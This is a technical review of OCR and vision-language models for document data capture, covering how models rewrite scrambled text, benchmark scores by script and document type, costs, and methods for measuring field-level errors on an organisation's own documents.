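They started with 112 English pages from an existing benchmark and rendered the text as clean images. In one version, they replaced key words with absurd ones of similar appearance, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In others, they swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in some of the words. The most extreme version consisted entirely of random strings of two to ten letters in mixed case. The table gives DeepSeek-OCR's average precision:

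| Text on the page | 64 tokens | 100 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.00% | 95.23% | 97.93% |
| Absurd words | 76.75% | 91.56% | 97.31% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.11% | 88.07% | 93.75% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.70% | 86.55% | 93.99% |
| Random strings only | 19.84% | 42.12% | 61.70% |

With 256 tokens, absurd words made almost no difference, but swapped letters still lowered the score by about four points. At the strongest compression, both lowered it by about ten. In some errors, the model had clearly replaced a scrambled word with a real one. It wrote "already" for "ayreadl" and "expected" for "eepetadr", which was originally "repeated".

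Random strings were far harder at every setting. Liang and colleagues then ran eleven other systems on the normal and random pages. These are some of the results:

| System | Normal text | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 (pipeline) | 94.44% | 89.53% |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.37% | 79.97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.69% | 56.78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.10% | 46.86% |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.83% | 38.04% |
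| MinerU (pipeline) | 8.94% | 3.67% |

PaddleOCR-v5 lost only about five points, which is good evidence that the random strings were legible. Liang and colleagues conclude that traditional pipelines withstand such changes much better than models that go straight from image to text. However, they tested only two traditional pipelines, and the other, MinerU, failed because its layout detector treated the whole page as a single region, which left the recogniser without usable input. MinerU did almost as badly on normal text, so its score is not evidence about language priors. The conclusion rests on one pipeline, and MonkeyOCR-3B, which is not a traditional pipeline, lost only 17 points.

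They also go too far in attributing most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes to "linguistic hallucination". A model that uses context to resolve a blurred word on a normal page usually gets it right. The random pages show how much the model depends on context, but not how often it would override a clear word.

The amount of strange text on a page probably matters a great deal. In FaithC4, where random words were scattered through normal prose, DeepSeek-OCR-2 got only about 4% of them wrong. The comparison with Liang's random pages is rough, because DeepSeek-OCR-2 is a newer model and the two studies use different scores. An invoice with a single reference code is more like a FaithC4 page, while a parts list consisting of codes is closer to Liang's pages.

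### Ancient Greek and Arabic

The studies so far mainly used modern languages with plenty of training text. In May 2026, Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar test in Ancient Greek and Arabic on the five open VLMs from the previous section, which described their errors on real scans. Kraken, a traditional engine trained on the same kinds of books, did best on those scans. Its median character error rate (CER) was 4.1% in Greek, level with LightOnOCR-1B, and 3.1% in Arabic, where the best VLM had 10.5%. Tesseract, which had no such training, did worse than most of the VLMs.

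For the altered pages, the team rendered texts in period typefaces and changed either the order of the words or the characters within them. The table shows the median rise in CER, in percentage points, from the normal version to the most heavily altered one:

| System | Word order, Greek | Word order, Arabic | Characters, Greek | Characters, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | −0.01 | −0.38 | +6.05 | +5.65 |
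| Kraken | +0.05 | 0.00 | +2.79 | +2.53 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | +0.20 | 0.00 | +12.61 | +14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +0.17 | +1.65 | +12.62 | +23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.35 | +1.02 | +42.45 | +26.24 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +0.62 | +0.79 | +17.09 | +11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.44 | +1.24 | +16.85 | +10.55 |

Putting the words in a random order made little difference to any system. Jumbling the letters hurt every VLM more than either traditional engine, in both languages. This suggests that the VLMs rely mostly on expectations about which letters form a word, and much less on which words form a sentence. Jumbled letters also hurt the traditional engines, which fits the earlier evidence that they too can learn common letter sequences.

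A model may make more errors on altered text because it is worse at reading unfamiliar sequences, so a higher error rate doesn't prove that it repaired anything. In Arabic, the shape of a letter also depends on its neighbours, so jumbling the text changes the letter shapes as well as the words. The team measured these changes in shape and found that they didn't consistently explain the errors.

### Image gain

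Karamolegkou and colleagues used a measure called image gain to find out whether a wrong word came from the page or from the language prior. They calculated the probability of each token that a model had written, with and without the image, while keeping the prompt and the preceding text the same.

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

The gain is high when the model needed the image to write that token, and near zero when it would have written much the same without the image.

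The invented serial number from the section on how VLMs read illustrates this. The model misread the smudged 3 in 4434 as an 8, giving the 8 a probability of 87%. From the context alone, it gave the 8 a probability of 95%. The gain is log(0.87/0.95), or about −0.09, so the image did not support the wrong digit. If the 3 had been clear enough to read correctly, the model would have given it a probability of 83% with the image and 4.8% without, a gain of about 2.9.

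Low gain does not by itself indicate an error. In the same example, the correctly read "e" in "due" also has a gain of −0.09.

Karamolegkou and colleagues could calculate image gain for only three of the models. On the Greek scans, they compared small visual confusions, such as a wrong accent, with replacements of a whole word. In olmOCR-2-7B, the gain for replaced words was 0.31 lower than for visual confusions on the same page, as expected if the model was guessing. In Qwen3-VL-8B it was 0.68 higher, so the image had contributed more to the replaced words than to the visual confusions. Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, replaced words had the lower median gain in all three models, but the team treats those figures as descriptive only.

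A fluent wrong word is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the page, since the model may have processed the image and misread it. Stray Latin letters call for the same caution. They had a high gain in Greek, where many capitals look like Latin ones, which points to visual confusion, but their gain in Arabic was usually close to zero.

Calculating image gain requires the model's token probabilities and a second run without the image, so operators can do it with some open models but usually not through a commercial service.

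### Remedies that reversed between scripts

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried to make the models more faithful without retraining them. Four of their methods work as follows:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Script mask | Blocks every token that contains characters from another script |
| VCD | Favours tokens that the real image supports more than a noisy copy does |
| M3ID | Favours tokens that become more likely when the model has the image |
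| Text correction | Gives the finished transcript, without the image, to a language model to fix |

The results for the two Qwen3-VL models are below, as changes in median CER in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

| Script and model size | Script mask | VCD | M3ID | Text correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, 2B | +74.7 | +0.25 | −1.06 | −0.28 |
| Greek, 8B | +62.1 | +0.13 | −1.73 | −0.02 |
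| Arabic, 2B | +0.09 | −2.95 | +7.76 | +0.87 |
| Arabic, 8B | +0.11 | −0.50 | +2.91 | +2.38 |

M3ID improved results in Greek but worsened them in Arabic. VCD helped in Arabic and had no significant effect in Greek. The script mask ruined the Greek output, probably in part because it left Qwen3-VL-2B only 769 usable tokens in Greek, compared with 4,197 in Arabic. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-OCR kept 3,426 tokens in Arabic and its CER still rose by 79 points. A fifth method, rejecting outputs that were far too long, improved no system's median.

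Text correction is the remedy organisations are most likely to add, since it works with any OCR system. It significantly improved four of the seven systems in Greek but made six of the seven worse in Arabic. Kraken, the most accurate system, worsened the most in Arabic, where its median CER rose by 4.5 points from about 3%. This fits Smith's warning about correcting text that is already accurate.

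The same method can help in one script and do harm in another, so good results on English documents don't by themselves justify using it for a different language.

### How far the results apply to ordinary documents

The altered pages in these three studies are computer renderings, which lack the stains, skew and faint print of real scans. Because the pages are rendered, the correct reading of every character is known exactly, but the studies do not show how a model behaves when text is both odd and hard to read. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama provide some evidence from photographed pages of handwritten solutions with planted errors. Ten VLMs replaced the wrong number with the arithmetically correct one in 7% to 32% of readings. They replaced it with an equally distant but incorrect number only three times in all. Models clearly repair errors on photographed pages too, although the arithmetic on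 these pages encouraged such repairs.

The alterations are also artificial. Few real documents contain "xkpmewqi" in the middle of a sentence, and real misspellings are usually milder. VLMs corrected some natural misspellings on the Uruguayan pages in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, but that study doesn't report how often. FaithC4 altered only words containing nothing but letters, so apart from the product-code test it provides no direct evidence about amounts, dates or invoice numbers.

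How often models rewrite words depends heavily on how researchers construct the test. Models restored at most about 5% of the scrambled words in FaithC4, but up to 59% of the misspelled words in Cheng and colleagues' pictures. These tests are useful for comparing systems under the same conditions, but they can't be used to predict how many words a system will rewrite in a company's invoices.

Nearly all the open models in FaithC4 and the Greek and Arabic study were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the commercial ones in FaithC4 were the lighter versions that companies sell for high-volume use. Greater size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, though. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that the larger ones read normal pages better but were about as sensitive to altered text as the smaller ones. Among the Qwen3-VL models,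 the 2-billion-parameter version was the least sensitive. The false equations also misled some much stronger commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether rewriting is avoidable

Gemini-3-Flash is the best evidence that a VLM can read altered text without rewriting it. On English pages, its WER rose by at most 0.23 points, it restored none of the scrambled words, and it made hardly any extra errors in the surrounding text. It also read normal pages well, so these results are not due to a weaker language model.

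However, the score covers only 456 of the 500 English pages, and the paper's count of failed outputs doesn't account for the missing 44. In Korean, the model's WER rose by up to 2.11 points. Cheng and colleagues report that it rewrote 11% of clearly printed misspelled words in the pictures of signs and packaging. A related model, Gemini-3-Pro, made more serious errors on real receipts and invoices. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) reports that models, "particularly Gemini", sometimes changed the price of a line item or invented a tax entry to make the sums add up.

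Gemini-3-Flash can copy scrambled English from a plain page. But a model that does this may still misread text when a picture suggests different wording or, as with a larger Gemini model, when a printed total differs from the expected one. Outsiders can't tell why Gemini-3-Flash copies scrambled text well, because Google hasn't opened it to the kind of inspection that researchers can carry out on Qwen.

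Training can reduce rewriting in open models. Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, which raised its rate of exact copies on clear images from 66% to 84%. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama trained three VLMs on true and false equations, but the models became 14 to 24 points worse at transcribing other handwritten mathematics. Mixing in general examples eliminated that loss, and the share of false equations that the models corrected fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. The data were too limited to confirm that corrections had halved relative to ordinary misreadings. Both experiments tested the models on the same kind of material they had trained on, so it is unclear whether a model that learns to copy false equations would also copy a wrong invoice total.

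## Choosing a system for a given kind of document

The best system for a stack of cheques may do badly on handwritten letters. Most capture systems follow one of four designs:

| Design | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR alone | An engine reads the page, and hand-written rules pick out the fields | Rarely invents text and records where each word is | Rules break when the layout or wording changes |
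| OCR text, then a language model | The language model sees the text but not the page | Copes with varied wording and leaves a transcript to inspect | Loses much of the layout and inherits misread characters |
| VLM alone | The model goes from the image to text or fields | Can use layout, stamps and tick boxes | May rewrite text and often gives no positions |
| VLM with image and OCR text | The model gets both | Has a second reading and word positions to draw on | Adds an OCR step, and the two readings may conflict |

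The OCR step doesn't have to be traditional. The two best pipelines in the product-code test used specialised VLMs for it.

### Invoices and delivery notes

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, compared the three designs that use a language model. The team, from SAP and Stanford, used about 1,000 business documents in many languages, some from supply chains and some from finance. Eleven general-purpose models had to return header fields and line items. SAP's own OCR engine supplied the text. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the two sets, for six of the models:

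| Model | Image only | OCR text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.6 | 68.3 | 71.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that powerful models may not need OCR. That conclusion is fair for the Gemini models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with images than with OCR text only on the supply-chain documents, where it scored 87.3 against 78.4. On the finance documents, it scored 66.4 with images and 69.8 with OCR text. A refined prompt later raised its average with images to 78.9, but the team didn't refine the prompt for the other two designs.

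Supplying both the page image and its OCR text helped models that read images badly, such as Claude 3 Opus. But it beat the better single input for only five of the eleven models, and by at most 2.8 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones read images better, so OCR text probably adds less accuracy now, although its word positions are still useful for finding a value on the page.

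Models working from images made the fewest errors overall but misread more characters. One read the part number "KL-840I" as "KL-8401". Models working from OCR text more often attached a value to the wrong field or row, such as taking a quantity of 12 from a neighbouring row when the correct quantity was 3. A language model sorted these errors, so the categories are rough, but they suggest including the image for tables with many similar numbers and OCR for pages of part numbers.

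### Recurring forms

Forms that always ask for the same fields make it worthwhile to train a model. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this on 750 synthetic bank cheques, from which each system had to extract the payee, amount, date and bank:

| System | F1 | Cheques with all four fields right | Seconds per cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OCR with hand-written rules | 0.395 | 0% | 8.6 |
| Azure OCR, then GPT-4.1 | 0.917 | 40.7% | 18.1 |
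| GPT-4.1 from the image | 0.909 | 45.4% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 from the image | 0.928 | 41.7% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on 2,998 cheques | 0.983 | 88.4% | 4.2 |

The errors in the first row came mostly from the rules rather than the OCR. For the name of the bank, the rules scored 0.264, while GPT-4.1 scored 1.000 using OCR text from the same service. Better rules might have closed some of the gap. For amounts, GPT-4.1 scored higher with OCR text (0.994) than with the image (0.963).

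The small trained model was the most accurate and the fastest, but when the researchers then tried it on 400 Indian-style cheques, it gave the date as "06/05/2024" on every one. All its training cheques were dated 2024. This kind of error is easy to miss because the date is correctly formatted, so anyone who trains a model on one form should test it on next year's dates and on any new version of the form.

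Tick boxes need to be tested separately from text. On synthetic insurance forms with 36 fields, GPT-4.1 got about 93% of the text fields right, as did the trained models. On nine yes-or-no fields, it got 48% right, compared with 99% for a trained model with only 500 million parameters. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but an operator can't assume that newer ones read tick boxes reliably.

### Long documents in clean print

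For clean print, the main question is whether the software copies the text or edits it. The DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible formats for people who can't read ordinary print, tested this in *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* using a 317-page Canadian public inquiry report. It compared about 70,000 words of prose and ran each tool based on a language model at least five times.

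| Tool | Confirmed errors per run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 (traditional) | 7 set to English, 1 with French added | "Utøya" became "Utoya" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | 4 | The surname "Mae" became "Mac" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, told to copy verbatim | 0 to 2 | "provided" became "provide" |
| Marker | 7 or more | "denturist" became "dentist" |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 8 to 12 | "disserved" became "dissolved" |
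| Mistral OCR | About 7 to 9 | "Portapique" became "Portuguese" |
| Equalify Reflow (uses Claude) | A few, plus about 260 changed quotation marks | "firehall" became "firehouse" |

With the right settings, both ABBYY and Gemini produced nearly perfect copies. ABBYY's remaining error was a missing accent, while Gemini's were small corrections that a reader wouldn't notice. The other tools changed names and facts. Mistral OCR replaced "Portapique", the community where the events in the report began, with "Portuguese" several times in every run. Equalify Reflow changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2", but only in one run of five.

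The DAISY Consortium also found that the text stored in a PDF can be wrong. It had planned to use the PDF's stored text as the correct version, and Gemini's output differed from it on 3.34% of the words. Most of those differences were errors in the stored text, which had "COvID-19" where the page showed "COVID-19". Extracting stored text takes little computation and adds no errors of its own, but an operator should first compare a sample with the page images.

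This is strong evidence, but only about one document. The comparison left out tables and paragraphs under 100 characters, so it hardly tested the short fields that matter in data capture.

### Handwriting

Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *DISCO*, compared OCR services with VLMs on several kinds of material, using at most 500 samples of each. The OCR services were Azure Document Intelligence and Mistral OCR, and the VLMs were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since Mistral OCR itself uses a language model, this is not a clean test of traditional OCR. The table shows the character error rate (CER):

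| Material | OCR services | VLMs, general prompt | VLMs, task-specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English handwriting | 9.9% | 17.5% | 15.1% |
| Photographed text in ten languages | 319% | 204% | 51% |
| French medical prescriptions | 70.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

The OCR services did better on handwriting, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. But the result depends on the VLM. In an earlier version of the paper, Benkirane and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini with a handwriting prompt had a CER of 8.0%, slightly better than Mistral OCR's 8.7%. The same kind of prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's CER from 16.3% to 20.1%. A prompt therefore needs retesting when the operator changes models.

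Neither approach came close to reading the prescriptions reliably. Some of the measured error may be extra text, since the VLMs tended to output more than the reference transcripts contained. Even so, a clinic would need a person to check all of the output before using it.

Benkirane and colleagues also had the systems answer questions about documents, and counted an answer as right if the correct text appeared anywhere in it. On single-page forms and letters, VLMs working from the image got 88.0% right, compared with 84.1% for OCR text passed to a language model. On infographics the figures were 77.8% and 73.5%. OCR text did better on multi-page documents, by 51.7% to 49.8%, but with fewer than 500 samples the difference could be chance.

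### Less common scripts

In June 2026, *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* tested ten systems on the script used for Hindi. It scored them with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many character sequences and words the output shares with the correct text. On 100 clean, computer-rendered sentences, all ten scored between 91 and 98. On 300 real scans, they were spread over 76 points:

| System | Clean renders | Real scans | Median CER, real scans |
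|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5 | 86.3 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 0% |
| Mistral OCR | 97.6 | 77.6 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.9 | 75.2 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 58.5 | 12.5% |
| EasyOCR (traditional) | 93.6 | 58.3 | 16.7% |
| olmOCR-7B | 93.4 | 40.5 | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.8 | 10.4 | 100% |

The sample is small, and the scans show single words or short phrases, which puts models built for whole pages at a disadvantage. The scans also come from old printed Sanskrit, while the clean sentences are modern Hindi, so the drop reflects a change of language and length as well as worse images. The ranking on the scans is more informative because every system read the same ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, a free model that runs on a single graphics card, beat GPT-5.5 on them by almost 17 points.

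On artificially blurred sentences, DeepSeek-OCR had the lowest median character error rate of any system, but its longest repetition loop made the output 71.6 times as long as the correct text. Unlimited-OCR, whose software blocks repeated sequences, never produced output more than 3.8 times as long as the correct text on the same images. An operator who runs an open model can add a similar safeguard.

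The study also trained a small model to correct the output of a cheap engine, EasyOCR. The corrector raised EasyOCR's score by 1.2 to 1.5 points but slightly lowered the scores of the three VLMs it was tried on. A corrector trained on one engine's mistakes shouldn't be reused with the engine that replaces it.

### What OmniDocBench and olmOCR-Bench score

Developers of document models most often report results on OmniDocBench, which Ouyang (2025), in *OmniDocBench*, introduced because earlier test sets consisted mainly of academic papers. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the overall score combines three parts:

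overall = (text accuracy + formula score + table score) / 3

Text accuracy is 100% minus the edit distance, which measures how much of the text would have to change. The table score compares structure and contents. GPT-5.2 scored 88.6 on text, 88.2 on formulas and 83.0 on tables, or 86.6 overall.

Small specialised models now lead this benchmark. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reports a score of 96.96 for its model, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.83. OvisOCR3 scores 96.74 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.91. Developers mostly test their own models, and a difference of a tenth of a point is no reason to choose one model over another. The general-purpose models in these comparisons are at least a generation old.

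A third of the score depends on mathematical formulas, which an invoice doesn't contain. As with the CER, a wrong digit also barely changes the score. On a page of 3,000 characters, it lowers the score by about 0.01 points out of 100.

High scores don't carry over to harder pages either. *WeVisDoc* (2026) reports 95.38 for its model on OmniDocBench. On PureDocBench, which shows the same generated pages in several conditions, the model scored 79.81 on clean images and 69.08 on real recaptured ones. Its score was therefore about 16 points lower on PureDocBench even with clean images, and poor images lowered it by another 11. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduced PureDocBench, shows models changing percentages and giving an amount in figures that doesn't match the amount in words.

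Dasanaike, who keeps a private benchmark for social scientists, points out that public tests also contain too much modern print and too few old records, such as handwritten censuses and degraded forms.

olmOCR-Bench works differently. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a collection of simple pass-or-fail tests on the output, like the tests programmers write for software. Its overall score can hide large differences between kinds of page. On Nanonets' *Gemma-4-E4B-it* results page, that small Google model passes 66.9% of the tests on tables but only 28.3% of those on old scans, for an overall score of 47.0%. Anyone consulting this benchmark should look up the category closest to their own documents.

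### A benchmark that weighs errors by severity

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tries to fix the problem of wrong digits going unnoticed. It criticises pass rates because a cosmetic mistake can count as much as a wrong number. Its own scoring is designed to deduct at least 10 points out of 100 from an otherwise perfect page for a single critical error, such as a changed amount, and nothing for a harmless change of format. In one example, Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that wasn't in the document. An older measure gave that output 98.6, the same as an accurate output, while the new measure gave it 58.7.

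The benchmark has 4,317 pages and covers text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and the position of items on the page. Five of the ten highest-scoring systems are shown here:

| System | Overall | Text | Tables | Forms | Price per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 81.8 | $0.028 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 77.8 | $0.065 |
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 81.2 | $0.004 |
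| Gemini 4 Argon, low effort | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 77.2 | $0.027 |
| Datalab (Accurate) | 81.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 75.8 | $0.010 |

Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, so someone else needs to confirm that LlamaParse ranks first. About 3 points of its 4.4-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 come from charts, so the two are close for a company that processes invoices. None of the ten best systems scored above 82 on forms.

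Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 are now among the best models at reconstructing tables. In August 2026, *FinixDoc* (2026) still described very large general-purpose VLMs as noticeably weaker at this, but that finding was based on older models and is now out of date. A small model can catch up if a separate step finds the tables first. Layout guidance raised the OmniDocBench table score of the model in *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) from 88.7 to 93.6.

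There is little evidence on the latest models. Claude Fable 5.2 is not among ParseBench-2's ten best systems, probably because it came out the same month. Roboflow (2026), a company that sells computer-vision tools, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 78.0% and GPT-6 Astra 71.4%, but these scores combine OCR with finding objects in pictures. On OCR alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% for transcription but 60.9% on tasks that require a single value, which are closer to data capture.

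### Cost, speed and privacy

At the prices above, reading 100,000 pages costs $400 with the cheapest LlamaParse setting, $2,700 with Gemini 4 Argon and $6,500 with Claude Opus 5.5. *Beyond Accuracy* puts Azure's OCR at $150 for the same number of cheques, or $300 if GPT-4.1 extracts the fields. Staff time usually costs more than any of these. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on a page, the review costs $0.25, almost four times what Claude Opus 5.5 costs per page. A more expensive model can therefore save money if it noticeably reduces the number of pages that need review.

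More reasoning may add time and cost without improving results. In Roboflow's OCR test, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% at low effort, taking 12 seconds and costing $0.034 per sample, and 77.6% at high effort, taking 39 seconds and costing $0.084. Adding an OCR step also made GPT-4.1 about six seconds slower per cheque in the test described earlier. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) likewise found that OCR slows down systems that sort documents by type, although using text and images together can improve their accuracy.

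An organisation that can't send documents to an outside company has to run the software itself, as the team working on the Uruguayan archive did. Hugging Face's *OCR* (2026), a list of open models reviewed in September, offers plenty of choice. Most have about 1 billion parameters and fit on one graphics card, but some licences restrict commercial use. A ban on outside processing excludes GPT and Claude, and also traditional OCR that runs in the cloud, such as Azure's.

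Running a model in-house has high fixed costs and almost no cost per document, so it pays off above a certain volume. *Beyond Accuracy* estimates $15,000 to develop a trained local model plus $734 a month for the hardware. Azure OCR with GPT-4.1 costs $8,000 to set up and $0.003 per document. Over the first year, the two cost the same at this monthly volume:

(15,000 − 8,000 + 12 × 734) / (12 × 0.003) ≈ 439,000 documents

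The same calculation gives about 58,000 one-page documents a month against a service that charges $0.027 per page and costs $5,000 to set up. The development costs are rough guesses for a pilot project. The researchers warn that a production system with heavy review requirements typically needs three to ten times as much engineering, which would raise both figures.

### Decision table

These are starting points for a trial on the organisation's own documents:

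| Documents | Start with | Reason | Test in particular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean print, exact wording needed | Traditional OCR with every language on the page switched on | Its few errors in the DAISY test were missing accents | Accents, columns, reading order |
| PDFs that already contain text | The stored text | Cheapest, and nothing rewrites it | A sample against the page images |
| Invoices in many layouts | A current VLM, with OCR text if reviewers need word positions | Strong models did as well from images as from OCR text | Totals, rows, missing fields |
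| Recurring forms, high volume | A small VLM trained on the form | 88% of cheques fully right, against 45% for the best untrained commercial system | New dates, new form versions, tick boxes |
| Recurring forms, low volume | OCR text passed to a language model | Low set-up cost and good accuracy on amounts | Dates, tick boxes |
| Complex tables | A current large VLM, or a small one with a layout step | Both score above 90 on table benchmarks | Values under the wrong heading |
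| Handwriting | An OCR service and a VLM, side by side | The better choice varied with the model and prompt | Names, numbers, crossed-out text |
| Damaged scans | A VLM, with a person checking important values | Lower typical error than traditional OCR on the Uruguayan pages, but more invention | Blank and illegible areas, repetition loops |
| Less common scripts | Several systems, including a large general-purpose VLM | Scores on real scans differed by up to 76 points | Real scans in that language, digits |
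| Serial numbers and product codes | A reader that copies random strings well, then separate extraction | The best pipelines in the product-code test worked this way | Lookalikes such as I and 1, against a master list |
| Confidential documents | Tesseract or an open VLM on the organisation's own hardware | No page leaves the building | Licence terms, speed on the hardware available |

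## Measuring the errors that matter on one's own documents

Suppose an invoice has 1,500 characters and a total of 1,250 euros, and the system reads the total as 7,250. The company then overpays by 6,000 euros, even though the transcript has an excellent character error rate (CER) of 0.067%, or one wrong character in 1,500.

A trial on an organisation's own documents should therefore count wrong values and what they cost. The steps are to sample real documents, have two people key the correct values, set the rules for what counts as a match, score each field, and then weight the errors by cost. The rules have to come before the scoring because it's tempting to excuse a favourite system's errors after seeing them.

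### Sampling real documents

The sample should consist of documents that actually arrived, drawn at random within groups based on type, scan quality and length. Rare groups need extra documents, and the overall rate then has to be weighted back to the normal mix. If faxes are 5% of the incoming documents, with 4% of their fields wrong, and everything else has 0.4% wrong, the overall rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.4%, or 0.58%. (This assumes that the groups have the same number of fields per document.)

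Scan quality can change which system is best. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) gave five small open language models clean text from forms and receipts, then text from three OCR engines. The model that did best on clean text lost its lead in 10 of 27 comparisons. Anyone who tests systems on neat PDFs could easily choose the wrong one for faxes.

Accuracy can also fall as documents get longer. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages. The systems that failed on long documents mostly left out whole records. The researchers work for the company whose product ranked first, so the ranking needs outside confirmation, but the drop in Gemini's score is a good reason to test long documents separately.

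Documents that software has flagged as suspicious don't belong in this sample. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, a study of medical data entry, electronic filters found 11 mistakes in 416 checks of people's ages, while random checks found one in 800. Filters help find mistakes, but a sample chosen by them would have overstated the error rate about twentyfold.

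### Keying the correct values

Two people type each field from the page without seeing each other's work or the system's output, and a third checks the page to settle any differences. They copy what is printed, including misspellings, and use agreed markers for blank and illegible fields.

Having one person type the data and then check it by eye is quicker than double entry but leaves more mistakes. In the experiment reported on the poster *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, and having a partner read the data aloud left 4.7 times as many. Double entry took 45% longer than visual checking, but the extra time is probably worth it for a test set of a few hundred documents.

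Some teams use models to reduce manual typing. For their real business documents, Zhang and colleagues accepted a value when several extraction systems agreed on it, and a reviewer settled the rest. They chose systems from different families because related ones share mistakes. Relying on agreement is riskier for misspelt names, since several VLMs could make the same correction.

### Fixing the matching rules

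Whether "12/03/2026" matches "12 March 2026" depends on the matching rules. Zhang and colleagues convert dates to one standard format and ignore differences in spacing. With few exceptions, they require everything else to match exactly, and they allow no tolerance for amounts. An international company also needs a rule for "1.250", which means 1,250 in Germany and 1.25 in the United States.

Small rules can noticeably change a score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, treating "true" and "yes" as the same answer raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on insurance forms from 73.8% to 76.8%. In *Bundesrecht* (2026), which tests software that parses German legal citations, expanding abbreviations fixed 94 of the 104 results containing the short form "S." for *Satz* (sentence). *Key Coverage Matters* (2026) reports a strict score alongside one that tolerates small differences at the edges of a value, which helps separate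 stray punctuation from real errors.

Amounts should get no partial credit. *KIEval* (Khang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "7000" and "1000", which differ by one character in four. A score based on edit distance would give 75% credit for mistaking one for the other.

Blank fields can inflate an accuracy score. In *Bundesrecht*, only 29 of 2,944 citations include a lettered subdivision, so a parser that always left that field empty would be right 99% of the time. It's better to report separately how often the system captures a value that is there and how often it leaves a blank field blank.

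Scoring line items requires a rule for matching rows. Khang and colleagues construct an example in which the output for a three-dish receipt contains every name, quantity and price, but attaches the quantities and prices to the wrong dishes. The usual F1 score is a perfect 1, even though no row is entirely correct. Their method pairs each output row with the correct row it most resembles and compares values only within that pair, which lowers the score to 1/3.

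Another measure is the number of corrections, meaning the values a person would have to change, add or delete. F1 counts a wrong value as two errors, one missing and one extra, although a clerk fixes it once. On one set of receipts, the output of the model Donut had 447 errors by the F1 count but needed only 228 corrections, a figure closer to the work a clerk would have to do.

### Scoring by field and by cost

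An overall score can hide one bad field. GPT-5's F1 of 0.928 on the cheques in *Beyond Accuracy* combines 0.999 for the bank, 0.970 for the amount, 0.870 for the payee and 0.772 for the date. This system might be acceptable to someone who needs only amounts, but not to someone who needs dates.

The next step is to estimate what an error in each field costs, including the time to find and fix it. Here are invented results for two systems on the same 1,000 invoices:

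| Field | Cost per error | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total due | €400 | 4 | 1 |
| Due date | €20 | 5 | 10 |
| Supplier address | €2 | 6 | 40 |
| All errors | | 15 | 51 |
| Total cost | | €1,712 | €680 |

System B makes more than three times as many errors but costs less than half as much. However, this result depends almost entirely on five wrong totals, and a four-to-one split could easily be chance. The company would need to test more totals before choosing B on this basis.

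### From fields to whole documents

Small error rates add up over a document. If each field is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 fields on an invoice are right is:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

So almost one invoice in ten has at least one error. For 99% of invoices to have no errors, field accuracy would have to be about 99.95%.

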